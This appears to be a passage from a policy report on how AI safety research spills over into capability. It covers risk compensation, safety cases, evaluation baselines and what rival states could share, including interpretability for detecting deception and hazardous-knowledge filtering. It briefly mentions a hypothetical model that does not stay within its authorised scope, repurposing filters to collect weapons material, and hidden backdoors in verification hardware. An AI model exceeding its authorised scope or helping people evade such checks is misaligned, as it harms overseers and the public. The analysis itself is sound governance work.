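Hendrycks and Mazeika welcome cheaper safety features because designers are more likely to include them. But a developer may respond to better safety by taking more risk elsewhere, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu and two colleagues study this possibility in a model of the trade-off between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a hypothetical breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems with little loss of performance. Every company and government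 learns about the breakthrough, but the systems that companies deploy several years later may be just as risky as before.

A simpler constructed example shows how this can happen. A developer decides how much power and freedom, x, to give its system. It earns x if nothing goes wrong. The chance of a disaster is x/k, where k is the developer's safety knowledge, and a disaster wipes out the earnings and costs the developer another 10. Its expected profit is

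x(1 − x/k) − 10x/k,

which is highest when x = (k − 10)/2. The table shows what happens when safety knowledge doubles from 12 to 24.

| Situation | Power and freedom given to the system (x) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough (k = 12) | 1 | 8.3% |
| After it (k = 24), if the developer can choose any x | 7 | 29.2% |
| After it (k = 24), if the technology limits x to 1 | 1 | 4.2% |

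The breakthrough halves the risk at any given level of power, but the developer responds by giving the system seven times as much power. The risk falls only if something, such as a technical limit or a regulator, stops the developer from more than doubling the system's power. Better safety therefore reduces risk most reliably when a developer is already getting everything it can out of its system. If fear of an accident is holding the developer back, it may use much of the improvement to increase performance.

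There is only one developer in this example. Modeling Cooperation likewise notes that worrying levels of risk compensation can occur without competition. Competition adds further conditions:

- **How much a small lead is worth.** Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.
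- **What competitors know about each other.** In the same model, states take less risk if they discover that they are far apart in capability, and more if they discover that they are close.
- **Relations between the competitors.** *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how enmity affects two states' willingness to cut corners, along with their relative technical knowledge and the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance.
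- **The level of shared risk.** *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that could cause a common disaster. Low risk sustains perpetual racing between them, and high risk rules it out. A technique that lowered the risk could therefore restart a race that fear had stopped.

These results follow from assumptions about what developers and states want, so they show that risk compensation is possible, but not how common it is. There is a little evidence about how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option. Governments and companies may behave differently from individuals in an experiment.

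*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, subsidising the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make the world safer unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

Capability research can also help developers make their models safer. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a rushed but reasonable developer that cares about both safety and usefulness. If each extra bit of usefulness is worth less than the last, a developer with a more useful model can reasonably give up more usefulness for safety. By the same logic, a developer that finds a way to make its model safe while losing less usefulness will probably use some of that gain to keep the model more useful. Redwood Research cautions that this tradeoff model works poorly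 when the usefulness lost has little to do with whether a safety measure is politically feasible.

### Shelved releases and safety cases

A safety fault could also keep a model from going on sale. Suppose a developer has finished a model more capable than anything it sells, but shelves it because the model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Suppose a developer is holding back a new model because of a safety fault. A technique could fix the fault without improving the model's coding or planning, so its spillover could be zero when measured against the same model without the technique. But if the fix leads the developer to release the model, customers get everything that the new model can do and the models already on sale cannot. This spillover through deployment lasts for as long as the developer would otherwise have held the model back. If the developer's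 own engineers would have fixed the fault in six weeks, an outside team that fixes it immediately brings the release forward by six weeks. If the developer would have given in to commercial pressure and released the model unfixed, the technique makes the release safer without bringing it forward.

Rules about training could have a similar effect. Suppose a government required developers to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, before they continued training their most advanced models. A new method for detecting deception might supply the last evidence a developer needs to start its next training run. Everything the developer gained from starting early would count as spillover from the detection method. Without the rule, the developer would have started anyway, and the method would have had no spillover by this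 route.

A stricter rule can therefore increase the spillover from safety research even as it makes development safer. A government that tried only to minimise spillover would have a reason to oppose the rule, which suggests that the government should look at total risk instead.

### Evidence for each baseline

Evaluators can compare a safety technique with at least four baselines, which require different evidence.

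| Baseline | Evidence needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the technique | Safety and capability scores from matched training runs | Any laboratory with access to the model |
| The same model with the next-best technique | A matched run with the best alternative, after similar effort to improve it | A laboratory, though people may disagree about which alternative is best |
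| What the world would have had at the same date | When others would have found an equivalent, and how much they would have invested | Nobody directly |
| What the developer would have deployed | Its release criteria, and what it would have done if the model had failed them | Mainly the developer, from private records |

The third baseline is the one that matters for the overall pace of AI, and it is the hardest to establish. No one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Publishing a technique also destroys some of the best evidence, because a product team two months from the same discovery will probably stop when it reads the paper, and no outsider will learn how close it was. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep unfinished work secret. People who move between laboratories take ideas with them, so a second laboratory's success may not be independent of the first's.

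The history of technology doesn't provide a reliable default either. Sandberg notes that several inventors sometimes have the same idea at about the same time, because the preconditions are in place and many people want it. But other ideas, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, were known for a long time but not used. An evaluator who assumes that somebody else would soon have found a technique will estimate a smaller spillover than one who assumes that it would have lain unused.

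Researchers who haven't yet published are in a better position than historians. They can ask forecasters how long an independent discovery would take, and record the answers before anyone knows the outcome. Nielsen suggests that prediction markets might help to evaluate future risks, and a market could cover this question too. The researchers can also wait to publish, and each month without a competing publication is some evidence that the technique is hard to find, although another laboratory may have found it and kept it secret.

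## How the verdict on sharing changes with the definition

The time others would have taken to find a technique depends on who they are. A forecaster interested in the overall pace of AI can use the date when any other laboratory would have found it. A state considering giving a rival the technique needs to know when that rival would have had it, which could be years later.

These two concerns correspond to frontier spillover and rival spillover, which Bucknall and colleagues treat as separate risks of cooperation. Suppose the leading state's best model scores 80 on a capability test, its rival's best model scores 70, and a safety technique adds 5 points to any model trained with it.

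| What the leader does | Leader's score | Rival's score | Frontier spillover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Hands over a technique it already uses | 80 | 75 | 0 | 5 |
| Invents a new technique with the rival | 85 | 75 | 5 | 10 |
| Invents a new technique and keeps it secret | 85 | 70 | 5 | 15 |

Someone who worries only about the overall pace of AI would see no harm in sharing a technique that the leader already uses. An official who worries only about the national lead would consider it the worst option in the table, even if both of them accepted every number.

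The rival's gain also depends on which models it can download. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put openly downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best ones, depending on the skill. If such a model scores 76, a technique that raises the rival's own model from 70 to 75 gives the rival nothing it couldn't have downloaded, unless it can also apply the technique to the downloaded model.

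A joint project can help a rival in ways that have little to do with the technique under study, because the rival's researchers get access to knowledge and equipment. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from ordinary AI research, the laboratory Microsoft set up in China in 1998. It contributed to both China's AI industry and the global frontier. Its first head later founded a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning.

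### Four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues consider four areas in which rivals might cooperate on safety: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They think verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on than the other two.

Verification means confirming a claim that somebody has already made, such as that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. Finding out what data the developer used would be an investigation. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run consumed probably doesn't affect how capable models become. But formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties that its developers didn't know about. States can reduce the risk of such discoveries by agreeing beforehand on what inspectors may look at. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example,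 members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for reporting accidents. Bucknall and colleagues expect little spillover from them because protocols mostly record what all the parties already know.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Software that speeds up safety experiments may also speed up capability experiments. Bucknall and colleagues think this effect may be small, since researchers already have so much software and hardware. They also think a rival would struggle to gain a large lead unnoticed on a shared system.

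Evaluations measure models without improving them, so they are unlikely to advance the frontier directly, although developers may work harder on a skill once there is a difficult test for it. The larger concern is that a rival might learn something useful from them. Evaluators use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks. A rival that receives a technique like this can use it in its own products. A good test of a dangerous skill would also let a developer who wanted that skill track its progress.

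The two harder areas therefore carry different risks. The main risk of sharing infrastructure is that it advances the frontier, because everyone can use it for other purposes. With evaluations, sharing mainly risks reducing the leader's advantage, because the leader may know elicitation techniques that the rival doesn't.

Bucknall and colleagues reach these judgements by argument, supported by historical examples. They did not measure capability before and after a joint project, and they say they aren't trying to identify the best areas definitively. Their point about elicitation comes closest to having data behind it, since researchers have measured how such prompts affect test scores. Their point about protocols holds only if both sides know similar amounts about securing a model, which could easily be untrue. If one side knows much more, writing down best practice for both will transfer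 knowledge to the other.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network. A state might want to share it because a rival that could detect deception in its own models would be less likely to lose control of them.

Examining a finished model doesn't change its answers, so a before-and-after test of that model would find no spillover. Any spillover would appear in later models, whose designers have read the research. There is at least one plausible case. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. The designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the attention mechanism used in most language models, built a simple test around this behaviour. Earlier alternatives of the same family did badly on it. The designers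 then created a layer that did well, and models built with it came close to attention-based models at predicting text.

Interpretability's share of the credit for this is uncertain, because engineers had used similar memory tests before anyone described induction heads, and the designers might have found the same weakness anyway. A single case also can't show how often interpretability leads to better designs. Most findings may never help a designer, and the average spillover would then be small even if an occasional finding had a large effect.

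The spillover probably depends on how general the finding is. If researchers learn to recognise deception from a pattern of activity in one model, their detector will be nearly useless to the rival, for safety or anything else, because the rival's model will have different internal patterns. A method for building detectors for any model would be far more useful for safety. But a method that finds the source of deception in any model might also find the source of arithmetic mistakes, which would help engineers fix them.

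### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or try to make a trained model unlearn it. Bengio and colleagues list both among their priorities, along with tests of whether somebody could easily train the knowledge back in. They consider data filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from a model that anybody can download.

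Filtering dangerous documents out of training data seems the easiest kind of safety research to share, because a rival gains no skill from it and may lose some. Suppose a training collection contains a billion documents, of which 1 in 10,000 would help someone make a weapon. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents removes 99,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. That is only 1% of the collection, but many of the harmless documents removed will be about biology and chemistry, so the model's knowledge of those subjects may decline much more than its average score.

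However, the same filter can be used to find dangerous material. About 1 in 100 of the documents it flags are dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the original collection. Someone who wanted to train a model on weapons research could keep the flagged documents and discard the rest. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from this, but a smaller group that obtained the filter might gain more. A general capability test would not detect this risk, because the technique does not improve planning or coding.

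Developers may be able to share unlearning methods with less risk than filters, since a recipient has to supply its own list of what to remove. But evaluators need questions about the dangerous subject to check that the method worked. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge involve sensitive information that could leak to the other side.

### Six kinds of research under five definitions

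The table gives verdicts on sharing six kinds of safety research under five definitions of spillover. Each verdict applies to a state sharing the standard version of that research. D marks a verdict based mainly on data, and A marks one based mainly on argument. In the correlation column, "high" means a strong relationship in either direction.

| Research | Any useful improvement | Rise in general capability caused by the technique | Correlation across models | Gain beyond the default trajectory | Gain to a rival |
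|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training for helpfulness | High (D) | Mixed (D) | High (D) | Low (A) | Low (A) |
| Training against misuse | Mixed (A) | Mixed (D) | Mixed (D) | Unknown | Low (A) |
| Calibration methods | High (A) | Low (A) | Mixed (D) | Unknown | Low (A) |
| Interpretability | High (A) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Removal of hazardous knowledge | Low (A) | Low (A) | High (D) | Low (A) | Mixed (A) |
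| Verification of computing use | Low (A) | Low (A) | None to calculate | Low (A) | Low (A) |

Only seven verdicts rest mainly on data, and all seven are in the first three columns. The last two columns, which a government needs most, contain only arguments and unknowns, because the answers depend on what other people would have done and what the rival already has.

Some of the verdicts are "mixed" because results conflict. Training against misuse has lowered reasoning scores sharply in some experiments and raised them in others. Calibration correlates strongly with capability under the Brier score but weakly under RMS calibration error. Improving calibration should have little effect on general capability under either measure, because adjusting a model's stated confidence doesn't change its answers.

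The verdict on sharing preference training can reverse with the definition of spillover. Human raters strongly prefer models that have had this training, so a government that counts any useful improvement as spillover should refuse to share it. A government that measures spillover by general capability will get different answers from different tests, since the training lowered GPT-3's reading comprehension and raised its score on another language test. A government that measures spillover by what its rival would gain should have no objection, because textbooks describe the method and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has already used reinforcement learning to make a model more helpful and harmless.

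This last verdict applies only to the standard method, which the rival already has. A better version that a laboratory had kept secret could give the rival a real advantage, and an agreement that permitted sharing "preference training" would cover that version too.

The verdict also reverses, in a different way, for methods that remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Scores on WMDP, which tests for such knowledge, correlate strongly with general capability, so an official who took a strong correlation as a sign of spillover would keep these methods secret. But removing the knowledge doesn't make a model better at anything else, so under the causal definition the same official should be willing to share them. Neither definition covers the risk that someone will use a filter to collect dangerous material.

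The verdict on sharing ways to verify computing use is the same under every definition that applies. A meter that confirms how many chips a data centre used for a training run doesn't improve the model, help anyone sell it or help a rival build a better one. There is no correlation to calculate, because the meter measures a data centre and doesn't score models. The verdict therefore rests on argument alone, but the argument doesn't depend on how anyone separates safety from capability.

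Low spillover means only that sharing would do little to make a rival's AI more capable, so a government could still have good reasons not to cooperate on verification. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed device and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such devices in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

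### How official texts describe what can be shared

The scientists and officials who meet in Singapore to set priorities for safety research have twice tried to describe work that competitors can share. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defined "areas of mutual interest" as research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. It said that some safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge" and compared them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

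In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues instead describe these areas as research and information on which developers can collaborate with "minimal downside risks". A technique could pass the 2025 test and fail this one. Suppose sharing a technique would prevent a great deal of harm but also noticeably strengthen a competitor. Sharing it may still be in the developer's interest on balance, even though the downside isn't minimal.

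Bengio and colleagues limit their scope to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Their glossary defines alignment, control and intelligence, but not capability. It defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, and alignment as making or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. For an assistant whose intended behaviour is to accomplish its user's goals, the two definitions overlap almost completely. Bengio and colleagues caution that the glossary only records how they use the terms.

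Some of their priorities would count as capability research under a broad definition. They call for AI tools that favour defenders against cyberattacks, and such tools must be good at finding and repairing software flaws. They also describe research on the reliability of AI agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard", because doubts about reliability are holding back adoption. If they are right, this research will produce spillover through deployment, which they regard as a benefit.

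Bengio and colleagues list certain risk evaluations among the areas for mutually beneficial cooperation and cite Bucknall and colleagues, who considered evaluations one of the two harder areas. The two positions are compatible, since Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on evaluations and think many tests reveal nothing sensitive. But Bengio and colleagues also want evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure. Documenting it makes the results easier to interpret and repeat, but also discloses the part that Bucknall and colleagues consider most useful to a rival.

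Governments have been much vaguer. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing, in nearly identical words, an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", but the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Neither statement defines capability or lists any research the two countries could share. InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that it was also unclear which incidents the channel would cover and what information each side would pass on.

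Some observers had expected more attention to definitions. In July, technology analyst Paul Triolo predicted that the first talks would try to settle basic ones, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. After the summit, he and other experts told the broadcaster VOA that they didn't expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation and thought a mechanism for reporting incidents was more likely. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo explains that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

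Reporting incidents is in the easier half of Bucknall and colleagues' list. They suggested that states agree on a common definition of an AI incident. A government can briefly notify another that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers without revealing how the agent was trained.

By November the plans included something closer to sharing research. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Whether this would give either side a useful advantage depends on what they share. A rule that developers should test for cyberattack skills before release reveals very little, but a full description of how to get the best performance out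 of a model during such a test could reveal a good deal.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Afterwards, Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be positive. When they asked what that meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

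The clearest result was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the two governments did not include this in any written statement. The agreement does not raise the question of spillover, because each side can promise to keep a human involved without giving the other any research.

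### Who chooses the definition

Without an agreed definition, each side can use the one that suits it. If a rival asks for a method that makes systems obey shutdown commands, a leading state that wants to refuse can argue that the method makes systems more useful. The rival can reply that it adds nothing to general capability. If the leader later wanted the rival to adopt the method, perhaps after a serious accident, it could use the rival's argument.

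The more definitions there are, the easier it is for an official who has seen the results to find one that supports either conclusion. Suppose there are five reasonable definitions, and each has an even and independent chance of giving a high or low verdict on a technique. The chance that all five agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so about 94% of the time the official can find a reasonable definition for either conclusion. Real definitions aren't independent, since a technique that greatly improves planning will probably look useful by several of them, so the true figure is lower. But an official could still argue either way about several rows in the table of six kinds of research.

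Rivalry also affects which definition seems natural. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips the same week. An official with this view would see almost any improvement in Chinese AI as harmful, even one that a safety researcher would welcome. Small gains to a rival also seem more important in a close race, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues in VOA's report on the incident channel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

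The two sides could try to agree on a definition and a set of tests before either knows which techniques will come up. A state that expects to be sometimes the giver and sometimes the receiver would then have a reason to choose a fair rule, but a state that expects always to be ahead would not, because it would lose nothing from a broad definition.

Bucknall and colleagues give some reason to doubt that such negotiations would stay neutral. They note that states and companies often use international standard-setting to promote their own interests. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. They say this requirement has, for example, let Chinese actors impose on foreign companies standards that benefit those actors and that they had largely pushed through. They add that such misuse is the exception and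 that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

Even with a neutral definition, evaluators would need the rival's help to calculate its gain, because only the rival can tell them how capable its best models are and which techniques it already has. The rival has reasons to mislead them. Reporting a large gain from a shared technique would reveal a weakness and give the leader grounds to refuse to share it. If the rival reports no gain, the leader can't tell whether the technique really adds nothing or the rival is hiding the gain to get the technique.
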